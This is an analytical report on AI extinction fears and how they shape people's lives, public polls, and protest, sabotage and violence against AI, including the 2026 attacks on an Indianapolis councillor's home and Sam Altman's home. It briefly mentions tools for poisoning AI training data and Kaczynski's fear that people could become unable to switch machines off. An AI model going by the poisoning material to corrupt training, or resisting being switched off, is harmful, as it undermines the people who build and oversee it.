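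Friends and colleagues make the estimate easier to accept. The narrator of *No one in my org puts money in their pension* did not believe the first person who told him that human-level AI was coming soon. After many similar conversations he began to read about it, and in the summer of 2018 he was listening to an audiobook of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Learning from well-informed friends is sensible, but a newcomer may mistakenly count ten colleagues who persuaded one another as ten independent pieces of evidence.

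### p(doom) as a social habit

People in these circles often ask each other for a p(doom). The term began as a dark joke, according to eWeek's *AI p(doom) Debate*, and by 2025 technology executives were quoting figures in public. Amodei had given 10–25% and Elon Musk 20%.

The figures are hard to compare because some include only extinction while others add lesser catastrophes, and the period may be five years or a century. News reports can also give different figures for the same person. Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* puts Geoffrey Hinton's estimate at about 10% within a decade, while IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* puts it at 10–20% over a few decades and notes that he calls it a gut feeling.

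Yampolskiy's 99.9% estimate also applies only if humanity does not fundamentally change course. Koçak and colleagues compared his reasoning with that of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the danger is overstated. They found that the two agree about what AI can do now and that extinction would be unacceptable, but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from failures. Evidence could settle some of that disagreement. Someone who hears only "99.9%" may mistake it for a measurement of the future and assume these questions are already settled.

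### "Death with dignity"

On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky announced a new MIRI strategy called "death with dignity" on the forum LessWrong. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment and would not even try very hard. Since survival seemed out of reach, he argued, people should help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

He then defined dignity mathematically as the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. The odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of survival, and anyone who doubles them earns one point. Moving from 50% to 67% earns a point, and so does moving from 0.1% to 0.2%. The scale therefore gives people something to work for even when their best efforts barely change the probability. Ten points would take humanity from 0.1% to about 51%. Yudkowsky agreed that enough dignity would in principle mean survival, but he told readers not to count on it.

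He advised people to keep doing useful work, such as research into what happens inside AI systems. That research might produce a warning that managers would ignore, but he thought the world would still be better placed with the warning than without it. He also wanted people to be ready in case his view of the problem turned out to be wrong in some helpful way.

Much of the post argues against desperate schemes. People who feel doomed, Yudkowsky wrote, tend to assume whatever would make their plan work, because otherwise everyone is dead. Someone who makes three such assumptions, each 10% likely, is planning for a world that has a 0.1% chance of being real. He added that such schemes usually do harm and take resources from better work. He also rejected both lying to keep people calm and breaking ethical rules for plans that would fail anyway. He knew that hopeless talk might lead some readers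 to act rashly, but he still thought people should speak plainly.

Many readers understandably took the post as a surrender, because Yudkowsky called survival unattainable and said he was now trying a little less hard after burning himself out. The slogan "dying with dignity" reinforced that impression. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, the best-known reply, points out that the phrase usually refers to terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives. The post's date also confused people, although Yudkowsky had made most of the same points in earlier discussions.

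His later actions count against that reading. In 2023 he called for a worldwide shutdown of advanced AI development, with governments prepared to strike a rogue data centre if necessary. In the forum discussion of that article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one commenter supported treaties with real enforcement but warned that this did not excuse reckless schemes, and referred readers to the 2022 post. MIRI moved from technical research toward policy and public persuasion. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) describes MIRI's objective as convincing the major powers to stop frontier AI development worldwide.

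The campaign for a worldwide halt marks a change in Yudkowsky's emphasis. In 2022 he had written that the problem was not mainly political, and that if the careful companies held back, a less careful one would destroy the world about a year later. A worldwide halt is meant to stop the less careful company too. He may not have become hopeful, though, since the 2022 post recommends working even at terrible odds.

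Press coverage of Nate Soares, MIRI's president, shows the same ambiguity. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025), an article in The Atlantic, described "a sort of fatalism" among people who expect catastrophe and quoted Soares as saying "We've run out of time" to put adequate technical safeguards in place. In October 2026, Mint quoted him as saying of extinction, "I don't think it's inevitable". The two remarks are consistent because Soares had lost hope that technical safeguards would arrive in time and wanted governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI instead.

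### Replies from within the field

Some of Yudkowsky's readers replied that he might be wrong. Suppose someone is 90% confident in a theory that implies humanity has a 1% chance of survival, and thinks the chance is 60% if the theory is false. Her overall estimate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60%, or 6.9%, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the theory is false. She then has good reason to do work that would help if it is.

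Yudkowsky answered that errors rarely make a hard project easier. When engineers misunderstand a rocket, it explodes. This is a fair warning to anyone with a particular safety plan, but it is less convincing as a defence of the prediction that every plan will fail, because that prediction also depends on a theory about machines nobody has built. *Maybe AI risk shouldn’t affect your life plan all that much* adds a historical reason for doubt, which is that people have always been receptive to claims that the end is near.

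Nobody in this dispute denies that small changes in probability matter. With eight billion people alive, raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% saves eight million lives in expectation. *Don't die with dignity* recommends the same strategy as Yudkowsky and objects only to the frame of mind. It borrows a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering, in which a losing player "plays to her outs" by identifying the cards that could still save her and playing as if she will draw one.

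Commenters objected to this as well. A card player knows what is in her deck, but nobody has a list of the ways humanity might survive. Yudkowsky's slogan at least encourages caution, whereas someone who wrongly believes she has found the only way may take terrible risks for it, and even a few such people could do serious damage.

The message of "Death with Dignity" probably helps some people keep working and discourages others, though nobody seems to have counted them. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* defends the post as a remedy for paralysis, because people who see no decent chance of success often stay in bed or spend their salaries on pleasure instead of taking the best option left. In the discussion of *Don't die with dignity*, its author reported second-hand that a leading alignment researcher had lost motivation after hearing Yudkowsky say so often that every plan would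 fail, but was unsure how large the effect was. Other readers said "Death with Dignity" had motivated them.

### Changes in life plans

*Mourning a life without AI* lists decisions that make less sense if superintelligence arrives within ten years, such as buying a house, starting a long education and paying into a pension. Some people have acted on this. In late 2026, Business Insider asked six AI safety experts about their money, and Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?* and Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen* report their answers.

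| Person | Stated risk from AI | Retirement saving |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% chance of extinction within a century, unless humanity changes course | Saves as much as possible |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | About 70% chance of catastrophe or extinction in his lifetime | Still plans for retirement |
| Nate Soares | More than 50% chance of extinction within ten years | Stopped about ten years ago |
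| David Krueger | More than 50% chance of extinction, possibly within five years | Spends no time planning for it |
| Adam Gleave | 15% chance of catastrophe or extinction over several decades | Saves more than before |
| Andreas Kirsch | No figure, but considers extinction possible | Has not changed his plans |

Yampolskiy's and Soares's estimates of the risk are closer than they look. If the risk stays constant, a 50% chance of extinction per decade leaves a survival chance of 0.5¹⁰ over a century, or about 0.1%, which is Yampolskiy's figure. Yet Soares saves no money, while Yampolskiy saves all he can because he would rather not be poor if he survives. At the same constant risk, money saved for a retirement 30 years away has a one in eight chance of being any use to its owner, which is a reason to save less but not necessarily to stop. Gleave saves more because he fears that AI will take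 his job.

Savings are therefore a poor test of what people believe. *You can't really bet on doom* suggests looking instead at whether they put time and money into the strategy they think could save humanity. By that test, Soares is not resigned, since he has worked on alignment for more than 12 years.

Krueger has also chosen not to have children and has turned down well-paid jobs in the AI industry. Other reports of changed family plans are weaker. Business Today's *'Our child won’t find work'* (2025) retells a Reddit post by a woman whose husband no longer wanted a child because he thought AI would leave it without work. She later attributed his remarks to burnout and self-doubt.

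Students have also changed their plans, for different reasons. Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) described Joshua Clymer, who took leave from Columbia University to work at the Center for AI Safety and did not expect to return. He wanted to help prevent a catastrophe while that job still existed. More recent cases mostly concern employment. The Greek news site in.gr's *Πώς ο φόβος της AI επηρεάζει τις επαγγελματικές φιλοδοξίες* (2026), drawing on The Guardian, describes Matthew Ramirez, who gave up computer science and applied to nursing school because he expected AI to replace junior programmers before he graduated.

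These are all individual stories, and the six experts are not a representative sample even of AI researchers. No survey seems to have measured how many people have changed their studies, savings or family plans because they expect AI to cause a catastrophe.

### Does the public feel any control?

Surveys usually measure powerlessness over AI in a person's own life. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* reports a survey of 5,023 US adults conducted on June 9–15, 2025. Asked how much control they had over whether AI was used in their lives, 57% said "not too much" or none, while 13% said "a great deal" or "quite a bit". The share who wanted more control was 61%, up from 55% in 2024. The 57% could include people who cannot avoid a chatbot at their bank, whatever they think about superintelligence.

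A question about government comes closer to measuring resignation. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults on February 17–23, 2026. The Next Web (2026) reports that 67% had little or no confidence that the US government could regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence that American companies could develop it responsibly.

The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults in an October 2026 AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. If Pew's 67% still held by then, nearly half of adults must have wanted government action while doubting that the government could regulate well. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, was pessimistic about his own influence, telling the newspaper, "I really don't have anything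 I can do to control it".

Two polls from September 2026 found support for slowing AI down. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos survey of 1,277 adults in which 55% said a slowdown would be good and 13% said it would be bad. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults on September 16–18, found that most people worried about AI models harming people on their own initiative, but very few wanted to stop AI completely. Neither result shows whether people think a slowdown is possible. A pollster could find out by asking whether anything governments or citizens do could affect if or when superintelligence arrives.

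### Resignation or mobilisation?

No study seems to establish whether people with a high p(doom) more often give up or take action. Such a study would have to ask the same people how likely they think catastrophe is, whether they think anything can be done about it, and what they have done. Psychologists who study fear have a theory about efficacy, the belief that something can be done, but they have mostly tested it on dangers other than AI.

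Nearly all of the best-known pessimists campaign or do research, but they are a misleading sample because journalists find them through that work and are unlikely to interview someone who quietly gave up. People can also feel resigned and still work to prevent catastrophe. One forum contributor, who compared short timelines to a terminal diagnosis, sought counselling, took antidepressants and spent more freely, but also kept saving for retirement, moved into an AI career and donated only to groups that work on existential risk.

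*Not the end of all value* describes some people who escape despair by deciding that alignment is easy after all or that superintelligence will never come, as well as others who commit further to alignment work or walk away. A survey that questioned people only once would miss the first group if it took place after they had changed their minds, because they would no longer report a high p(doom).

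## The record of disruption, sabotage and violence against AI

Most people who try to stop AI stay within the law, and many of those who break it do so peacefully. But saboteurs in Europe have set fire to building sites and power lines, and in April 2026 people attacked two homes in the United States. Only one of these attacks was clearly about superintelligence.

### Blockades and hunger strikes

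PauseAI, which the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, campaigns for an international halt to the training of the most powerful AI systems. Its volunteers march, picket company offices and write to politicians. Its rules forbid violence and lawbreaking. Stop AI, a smaller group in the San Francisco area, wants a permanent ban on superintelligence and accepts that its members may go to jail for peaceful protest.

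In October 2024 and February 2025, Stop AI members blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and police arrested several of them. Prosecutors brought minor charges such as trespassing. The group welcomed a trial because it wanted a jury to hear about the risk of extinction. In November 2025, an investigator from the public defender's office walked onto a theatre stage where Sam Altman was speaking and tried to serve him a subpoena to testify.

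Later that month, Stop AI announced that it had expelled a member. The group said that he had assaulted a colleague and renounced nonviolence, and that it had warned the police he might be a danger to AI company employees. OpenAI temporarily locked down its San Francisco offices.

At the start of September 2025, Guido Reichstadter, one of Stop AI's founders, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, demanding that the company leave the race to build advanced AI. Within days, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet began hunger strikes outside Google DeepMind in London. They asked only that its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, publicly promise to stop developing more powerful models if the other leading companies did the same. This condition avoided the usual objection that a company that stops alone loses, since DeepMind would have to stop only if its rivals did. Trazzi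 ended his strike after about a week, Sheremet after a little over two weeks and Reichstadter after about a month. Neither company agreed to the strikers' demands.

### Spoiled data and reluctant employees

Nobody knows how many people secretly interfere with AI, because they have good reasons to hide it. The best-known tool for this is Nightshade, which researchers at the University of Chicago released in January 2024 for artists who want to spoil AI training on their pictures. People downloaded it about 250,000 times in five days, but many of them may never have used it, and no AI company has publicly blamed it for a failed model.

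In January 2026 an anonymous project called Poison Fountain began asking website owners to help spoil AI training data. Its organisers say that machine intelligence threatens humanity and that they want to damage it. This is closer to sabotage than Nightshade, whose makers want companies to pay for images. Poison Fountain does not involve violence or break-ins.

Employees who undermine AI projects at work seem to be common, but only under a loose definition. In a 2025 survey by Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, 31% of employees admitted to "sabotaging" their employer's AI strategy, a figure that includes people who refused to use the tools. Someone who ignores a chatbot because it makes mistakes is not resisting superintelligence, and Writer has a commercial interest in presenting reluctance as a problem to solve. There seems to be no public case of an employee at a leading AI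 company secretly damaging a model to prevent a catastrophe.

### Attacks on infrastructure

The costliest attacks have taken place in Europe, and the attackers there were mostly anarchists. The table lists five attacks described in *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026), written for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague.

| Date | Target | Stated motive | Harm |
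|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Tesla's car factory at Grünheide, near Berlin | Environmental damage and surveillance | Production stopped for several days; Tesla put the cost at several hundred million euros |
| November 2025 | Building site of an AI campus at an Equinix data centre in Meudon, near Paris | Mass surveillance and the war in Gaza | Fire, cost unknown |
| January 2026 | Power cables in Berlin | Fossil fuels and the electricity that AI data centres use | 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses lost power |
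| April 7, 2026 | Building site of a technology centre at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, a university in Pisa | Links between technology, research and war | Extent unknown |
| April 7, 2026 | Electrical facilities near Bourges, in central France | Links between technology, research and war | Extent unknown |

The Vulkangruppe ("Volcano Group"), an anarchist network, carried out the attack at Grünheide and claimed the one on Berlin's cables. Anarchist cells claimed the other three. Lubrano names no suspects for any of the five attacks. He credits the Vulkangruppe with at least 13 attacks since 2011, including some on railways and power lines. German federal prosecutors took over the investigation of the Berlin attack in January 2026.

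AI matters to these attackers mainly because of who uses it and what it consumes. The Meudon group accused Equinix of working with the companies that build AI weapons and surveillance systems for Gaza and border control. In Berlin, the Vulkangruppe objected to data centres because they use so much power. The Bourges attack targeted arms factories and the Grünheide attack targeted a carmaker, so neither was an attack on AI in any ordinary sense. Nothing in Lubrano's account suggests that any of the five groups feared losing control of a superintelligent machine, and nearly all of their complaints would remain if AI stopped improving.

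The Berlin attack mostly cut power to ordinary households, although the group said it was fighting the fossil fuel industry and data centres. In a similar incident in the city earlier, in 2025, attackers burned pylons that supplied the Adlershof technology park. Tens of thousands of homes went without electricity for days, and the damage cost tens of millions of euros.

A broader definition would make the list much longer. Saboteurs disrupted high-speed trains for about 800,000 passengers at the opening of the 2024 Paris Olympics, and said in their message that the Games were a testing ground for mass policing. Lubrano speculates that they may have had AI surveillance in mind. During the 2025 Cannes Film Festival, arsonists cut power to about 160,000 homes and said they were also targeting important technology factories nearby. Both were attacks on technology in some sense, but it would be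 a stretch to call either one an attack on AI.

Cameras are the most frequent target in the United States. McCabe (2026) studied anti-AI violence in *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026), the study found that by early September vandals had destroyed more than 240 Flock Safety cameras, which use AI to read number plates. Opposition to the cameras is about surveillance, and the people who destroy them may have no view on superintelligence.

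### The shots at Ron Gibson's home

Shortly before 1 a.m. on April 6, 2026, someone fired repeatedly through the front door of Ron Gibson's home. Gibson, a Democratic member of the Indianapolis City-County Council, and his eight-year-old son were asleep inside and were not hurt. Wu reports in *Shots fired at home of Indiana politician* that bullets landed a few steps from the table where the boy plays. The attacker left a note on the doorstep that read "No data centers".

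Exame reported 13 shots, while Gibson said there were at least 15, according to WIBC's *Councilman Speaks After Shots Are Fired at His Home*. The police called the shooting isolated and targeted, and the FBI joined the investigation. There was still no record of an arrest in late October.

Five days before the shooting, a city commission had approved a rezoning for a $500 million data centre in Gibson's district, and he had spoken in favour of it. Residents of Martindale-Brightwood, the historically Black neighbourhood where the developer, Metrobloks, wants to build, had protested for months. They worried about pollution and the water and electricity the centre would use. The area had already suffered from industrial sites, including a lead facility. Metrobloks responded that it had studied the noise and planned for the soil, and that the project would bring jobs and tax revenue.

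All of these objections would apply equally to a data centre that was not used for AI. Until the police identify the attacker, the note is almost the only evidence of motive, and it contains no reason for opposing data centres. The attacker may have had larger fears about AI, but the timing suggests that the local dispute was the motive. Elsewhere, voters have settled similar disputes lawfully. Residents of a town of 12,000 near St. Louis voted out all the incumbents on their council after it approved a data centre (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels*).

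### The firebombing of Sam Altman's home

Four days later, an attack in San Francisco had a motive much closer to the fears of extinction described earlier. The suspect, Daniel Moreno-Gama, is a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, who attended community college and worked at a pizzeria. He has pleaded not guilty, and no court has yet ruled on his guilt.

The federal case rests on an FBI agent's affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), which describes surveillance video of Moreno-Gama throwing a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns, at about 3:37 a.m. on April 10. The top of a driveway gate caught fire. At about 5 a.m. he reached OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, and struck the glass doors with a chair. Security staff said he told them he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there with incendiary devices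 and a jug of kerosene. Nobody was hurt at either place, and by early May officials had not said whether Altman was at home.

Moreno-Gama was also carrying a three-part document he appears to have written. The first part, "Your Last Warning", states that he had "killed/attempted to kill" Altman and lists names and what seem to be addresses of AI companies' chief executives, board members and investors. Moreno-Gama wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to set an example to prove he was sincere. The second concerns "our impending extinction" and the danger AI poses to humanity. The third is a letter telling Altman, if he survived, to take it as a divine sign and redeem himself. Villalobos adds that Moreno-Gama apparently emailed a similar version to people at his former college on the day of the attack.

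Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that an earlier newsletter attributed to him predicted that AI would cause human extinction. According to Lubrano, he had also called for "Luigi'ing" technology executives, a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of murdering the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. But his lawyer, Diamond Ward, said he had publicly advocated peaceful ways of dealing with the danger from AI, AP reported. Both descriptions could be accurate if his views changed, or if he said different things to different audiences.

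His link to the organised movement was slight. According to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026), PauseAI said he had no role in the group but had joined its Discord forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. None contained an explicit call to violence, though one had been flagged as "ambiguous". PauseAI has an interest in playing down the connection, but its figures are specific enough for investigators to check. Discord banned him after the attack.

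#### The charges

California prosecutors have brought eight charges, including attempted murder of Altman and of a security guard at his home. The others include attempted arson and attempted criminal threats. The eight charges together carry between 19 years and life in prison.

The two federal charges are attempted destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries a sentence of 5 to 20 years, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10 years. Federal law counts an incendiary device as a firearm, so the second charge need not involve a gun. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that police did later learn of a gun, which a housekeeper found in a hotel room registered to Moreno-Gama. The US attorney, Craig Missakian, promised to treat the case as domestic terrorism, but neither federal charge requires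 prosecutors to prove a political motive.

The police have also considered whether he had help. In June they were trying to identify a young woman who had called his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. She could have been an accomplice or a friend who knew nothing about the attack.

#### Planning and mental illness

Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on May 5. Exame reports that he has also denied the federal ones. His lawyers say that he was in a mental health crisis and did not want to hurt anyone, and that prosecutors have turned what Ward calls a "vandalism case" into attempted murder to please a billionaire. The lawyers do not argue that someone else threw the bottle. Ward told reporters in April that Moreno-Gama has a history of autism and mental illness, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense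 Says*.

Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* describes a bail hearing in May. Ward said Moreno-Gama had no criminal record, had sought treatment for problems including psychosis, and had begun seeing a psychiatrist in February. The prosecutor, Heather Trevisan, answered that Moreno-Gama had spent weeks renting a car, getting a gun and ammunition, driving from Texas and finding Altman. She also complained that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report before handing it over. Judge Kenneth Wine called it extraordinary to throw a firebomb at someone's house, "no matter how incompetently". He accepted that Moreno-Gama might be seriously ill, but kept him in jail as a danger to the public.

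Weeks of preparation make it harder to argue that he acted on a sudden impulse, but they do not rule out psychosis, since a person can plan carefully around a delusion. The document is also a problem for the defence, because in it he states an intention to kill, and the attempted murder charges depend on intent. If he was psychotic when he wrote it, a jury may still have to decide how far to take his words at face value.

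At the latest known hearing in the state case, on July 8, the court heard that Moreno-Gama has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant receives treatment instead of going to trial. His lawyers had sought diversion in June but were no longer pursuing it, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Ward said Moreno-Gama had acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was now receiving treatment. The judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19, when prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial.

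### The gunfire two days later

At about 1:40 a.m. on Sunday, April 12, someone in a passing car fired a gun near Altman's home. Police traced the car and arrested a 25-year-old and a 23-year-old. Many people took this for a second attack on Altman. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home struck by gunfire* (Shapiro, 2026) reported, citing police, that shots had hit the house, though it was unclear whether the suspects had targeted it. Quiroz-Gutierrez also counted two attacks in three days but noted the same doubt.

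There is very little evidence of an anti-AI motive. Police arrested the pair for negligent discharge of a firearm. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News (2026) that the incident had no connection to Altman and that nothing indicated anyone had targeted his home. OpenAI had little reason to say this if it believed otherwise, since its chief executive's safety was at stake. Unless new evidence appears, the shooting does not belong in a list of attacks on AI.

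### Counting the attacks

The CSIS study concluded in October 2026 that opposition to AI could become a new source of terrorism in the United States, but that no wider or coordinated campaign existed. The attacks in Indianapolis and San Francisco killed no one, and the study found no link between the attackers, no organisation directing them, and no sign that independent attackers were inspiring one another.

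The dates support the finding that one attack did not inspire the other. Moreno-Gama checked into his San Francisco hotel on April 6, according to Maxwell, the same day as the Indianapolis shooting. If he drove there from Texas after weeks of preparation, as prosecutors say, he must have left before the shooting at Gibson's door.

The absence of deaths is less reassuring, because an attacker who fires at least 13 bullets into an occupied house could easily kill someone. Trevisan said it was "frankly luck" that nobody died in San Francisco. Earlier opponents of technology have killed people. Theodore Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, murdered three people and injured 23 in a bombing campaign that began in 1978. In 2011 a Mexican group called Individualists Tending Towards the Wild killed a nanotechnology scientist.

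Researchers also reach very different totals because they use different definitions. CSIS defines terrorism as violence by people outside government who intend to kill and who want to advance a political goal by intimidating a wider public. It counts both April attacks as terrorism. However, nobody has identified the Indianapolis attacker, whose intent to kill is inferred, and the defence in the San Francisco case denies any intent to kill. Most of the European sabotage falls outside the definition because the attackers targeted cables and buildings. Lubrano counts such sabotage as anti-technology violence, so he describes dozens of incidents while CSIS counts two. He agrees that the incidents do not form a coordinated international campaign, though he sees some coordination among the European groups and a tendency to choose similar targets.

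There is no comprehensive database of attacks on technology. Existing databases file them under headings such as "anarchist", "radical environmentalist" or "right-wing", and Lubrano wants researchers to reclassify them. Europol, the European Union's police agency, attributes 36% of terrorist attacks in Europe in 2025 to left-wing and anarchist groups, but that figure does not show how many targeted technology, let alone AI. Lubrano believes the violence is escalating. He may be right, but the apparent increase could also reflect the attention that several dramatic incidents within a week in April 2026 drew to a kind of sabotage that had gone on for years without much notice.

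## How opposition to AI turns into violence

Millions of people share the fears and complaints that attackers have cited, but almost none of them attack anyone. Researchers have so far explained where these grievances come from better than why a particular person acts on them.

### Three kinds of grievance

*Stop the Machines* (Lubrano, 2025) finds three recurring grievances in the history of resistance to technology. A material grievance is about livelihood, as when a translator loses her clients to software. An ontological grievance is about a person's sense of who she is and her ties to other people and to nature. The translator might find another job at the same pay and still feel that her skill no longer means anything. An existential grievance is the belief that technology threatens humanity itself. Lubrano uses "existential" broadly, to cover an anarchist who expects a high-tech prison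 state as well as someone who fears human extinction.

The most violent opponents of technology hold the existential grievance. They have given up on regulation and want to destroy modern technology. Lubrano studies three milieus where this view has spread.

| Milieu | What its members believe about technology | Usual targets |
|---|---|---|
| Insurrectionary anarchists | A technological elite is using it to build a "prison-society" | Infrastructure, research centres and companies; they mostly avoid killing |
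| Eco-extremists | It is at war with wild nature, and they fight on nature's side | Anyone and anything that stands for industrial civilisation |
| Eco-fascists | It cuts the bond between a race and its land | Non-white people, "race traitors" and infrastructure |

These groups would normally be enemies, but they all expect an apocalypse. The anarchists think the decisive conflict has already begun, the eco-extremists think industrial civilisation will destroy itself, and the eco-fascists think a race war will purify society. Lubrano argues that this expectation makes violence seem both urgent and legitimate. Eco-fascists welcome the collapse and want to hasten it, whereas people who expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone want to prevent that.

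The European saboteurs mostly fit the first row of the table. The American cases fit badly, and no public information places Daniel Moreno-Gama, the suspect in the firebombing of Sam Altman's home, in any of the three milieus. In GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), the extremism researcher Jordyn Abrams distinguishes extremists whose whole aim is to destroy technology, or one technology such as AI, from those for whom technology is one complaint among many. Abrams's *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (2026) gives an example of the second kind, an alleged plot in June 2026 to attack a martial-arts event at the White House. One suspect had reportedly been in contact with a religious anti-government group whose many grievances included data centres' water use.

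### Kaczynski's indivisible system

All three milieus draw on Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. Lubrano told a panel in July 2026 that being an anti-technology extremist while ignoring Kaczynski is "like being a communist without dealing with Marx", according to The National's *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (2026).

Kaczynski, a mathematician, set out his views in *Industrial Society and Its Future*, a manifesto that the Washington Post printed in 1995 after he offered to stop his bombing campaign in return. He argued that people need to reach serious goals by their own efforts, and that industrial society leaves them with trivial ones. He also thought that nobody controls the system, and that new technologies become required even though people are free to refuse them at first. Nobody had to drive when cars were new, but cities then spread out until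 people without cars could hardly get to work.

His case for destroying everything also depends on the claim that the parts of modern technology cannot be separated. Advanced medicine needs chemistry, electronics and an economy rich enough to pay for them, so a society that wanted to keep its hospitals would have to keep most of the rest. He concluded that reform was hopeless and that only the collapse of the whole system would free people. Lubrano calls this view of technology the "megamachine". It helps explain why saboteurs who hate surveillance will burn a power cable, since they believe every part keeps the others running.

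Kaczynski was right that the parts of modern technology depend on each other, but he was wrong to conclude that society can't reject the harmful parts and keep the rest. Governments phased out the gases that were destroying the ozone layer without giving up refrigeration, and human cloning remains off limits in countries with advanced medicine.

Kaczynski also wrote about AI. He thought people might come to rely so heavily on machines' decisions that they could no longer safely switch the machines off, and many AI researchers now have a similar fear. Lubrano said on the panel that such passages once seemed far-fetched and now seem relevant. But people who campaign for a ban on superintelligence assume that society can give up one technology and keep the others, which Kaczynski denied. On this point he was closer to the founders of Mechanize, who also think that nobody can steer technology,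 although he wanted to destroy it and they want to speed it up.

### Harm with no obvious author

Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a political scientist at the Royal Military College of Canada, thinks grievances about AI will spread well beyond Lubrano's three milieus. In *Beyond Misuse* (2026), an article in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel, he sorts these grievances by whether they concern the economy, the power of states and institutions, or personal and social life. He argues that all of them involve an "accountability gap."

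Suppose a computer system rejects a woman's claim for disability benefits. The official she speaks to did not make the decision and cannot explain it. The engineers who designed the system finished their work months earlier and had never heard of her. The company that sold it says the agency chose how to use it. She has been seriously harmed and cannot find anyone who is responsible.

People mobilise more readily against a culprit they can name, and may become resigned when they cannot name one. Veilleux-Lepage expects some of them to instead blame whoever or whatever is visible, such as a famous chief executive, a councillor who approved a data centre, or the data centre itself.

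His second mechanism is speed. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within months of its launch, while courts, regulators and retraining schemes take years to adapt. When harm arrives much faster than any remedy, people conclude that lawful complaint is useless. He says they are often right, and he regards that conclusion as the most consistent precondition for violence. Imagined harm can also lead to violence. In 2020 people attacked mobile phone masts because they believed 5G signals were spreading COVID-19.

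Surveys give some support to the point about lawful complaint. PsyPost's *Political anger fuels support for violence mainly when voters feel ignored* describes a study in which anger was associated with support for antisocial political behaviour, including threats and violence, among people who thought public officials did not care about their opinions. UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention's *Do Americans support political violence?* reports that, in a survey about recent events in people's lives, those who said "I gave up on politics" had become more supportive of political violence. Neither finding is about AI, and both concern opinions rather than attacks.

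The accountability gap explains the known attacks less well. Residents of Martindale-Brightwood in Indianapolis knew who had backed the data centre, because Ron Gibson had spoken for it in public. If his attacker was angry about that decision, he did not need a substitute culprit. Moreno-Gama wrote about a future extinction, a fear that Veilleux-Lepage himself treats separately because the harm has not happened yet. The arson at Meudon fits better, because the attackers could not reach the people who used AI weapons in Gaza and burned a building site instead. None of the attacks described earlier seems to have come from someone like the woman with the rejected claim.

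Veilleux-Lepage presents his article as a theory and does not test it against a representative set of cases. One type of attacker he describes, the AI researcher who turns to sabotage out of guilt over his own work, has no publicly known examples yet.

### Radical opinions and radical acts

Veilleux-Lepage explains why so few aggrieved people become violent by drawing on the psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko, who separate radical opinion from radical action and describe each as a pyramid. The opinion pyramid rises from people with no interest in a cause, through sympathisers and people who think violence for the cause is justified, to those who feel a personal duty to commit violence. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through lawful activists and lawbreakers, to terrorists. A person can be high on one pyramid and low on the other. Some people justify killings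 all their lives without acting on their views, while others join a violent group because a friend did and adopt its beliefs later.

Approval of violence can be far more common than violence itself. In an Emerson College poll in December 2024, about a week after a gunman killed UnitedHealthcare chief executive Brian Thompson, 41% of voters aged 18 to 29 called the killing at least somewhat acceptable. That share represents millions of people, hardly any of whom have attempted a similar attack.

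The traits that predict support for political violence also differ from those that predict committing it. *What Predicts Support for Political Violence?*, a reanalysis of research from 1995 to 2025, found that young adults are the most likely to support political violence in many recent surveys, especially in the United States. It found little evidence that gender predicts support, although research on people who commit violence has found that gender does predict who commits it.

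A person can have a high p(doom), or even want to abolish modern technology, without turning to violence. *When technology becomes target political violence*, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a group called Anti-Tech Revolution that wants to dismantle the technological system by legal and non-violent means. The institute regards PauseAI and Stop AI, which want much less, as expressions of genuine public concern rather than extremism.

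### Why fear cannot identify attackers

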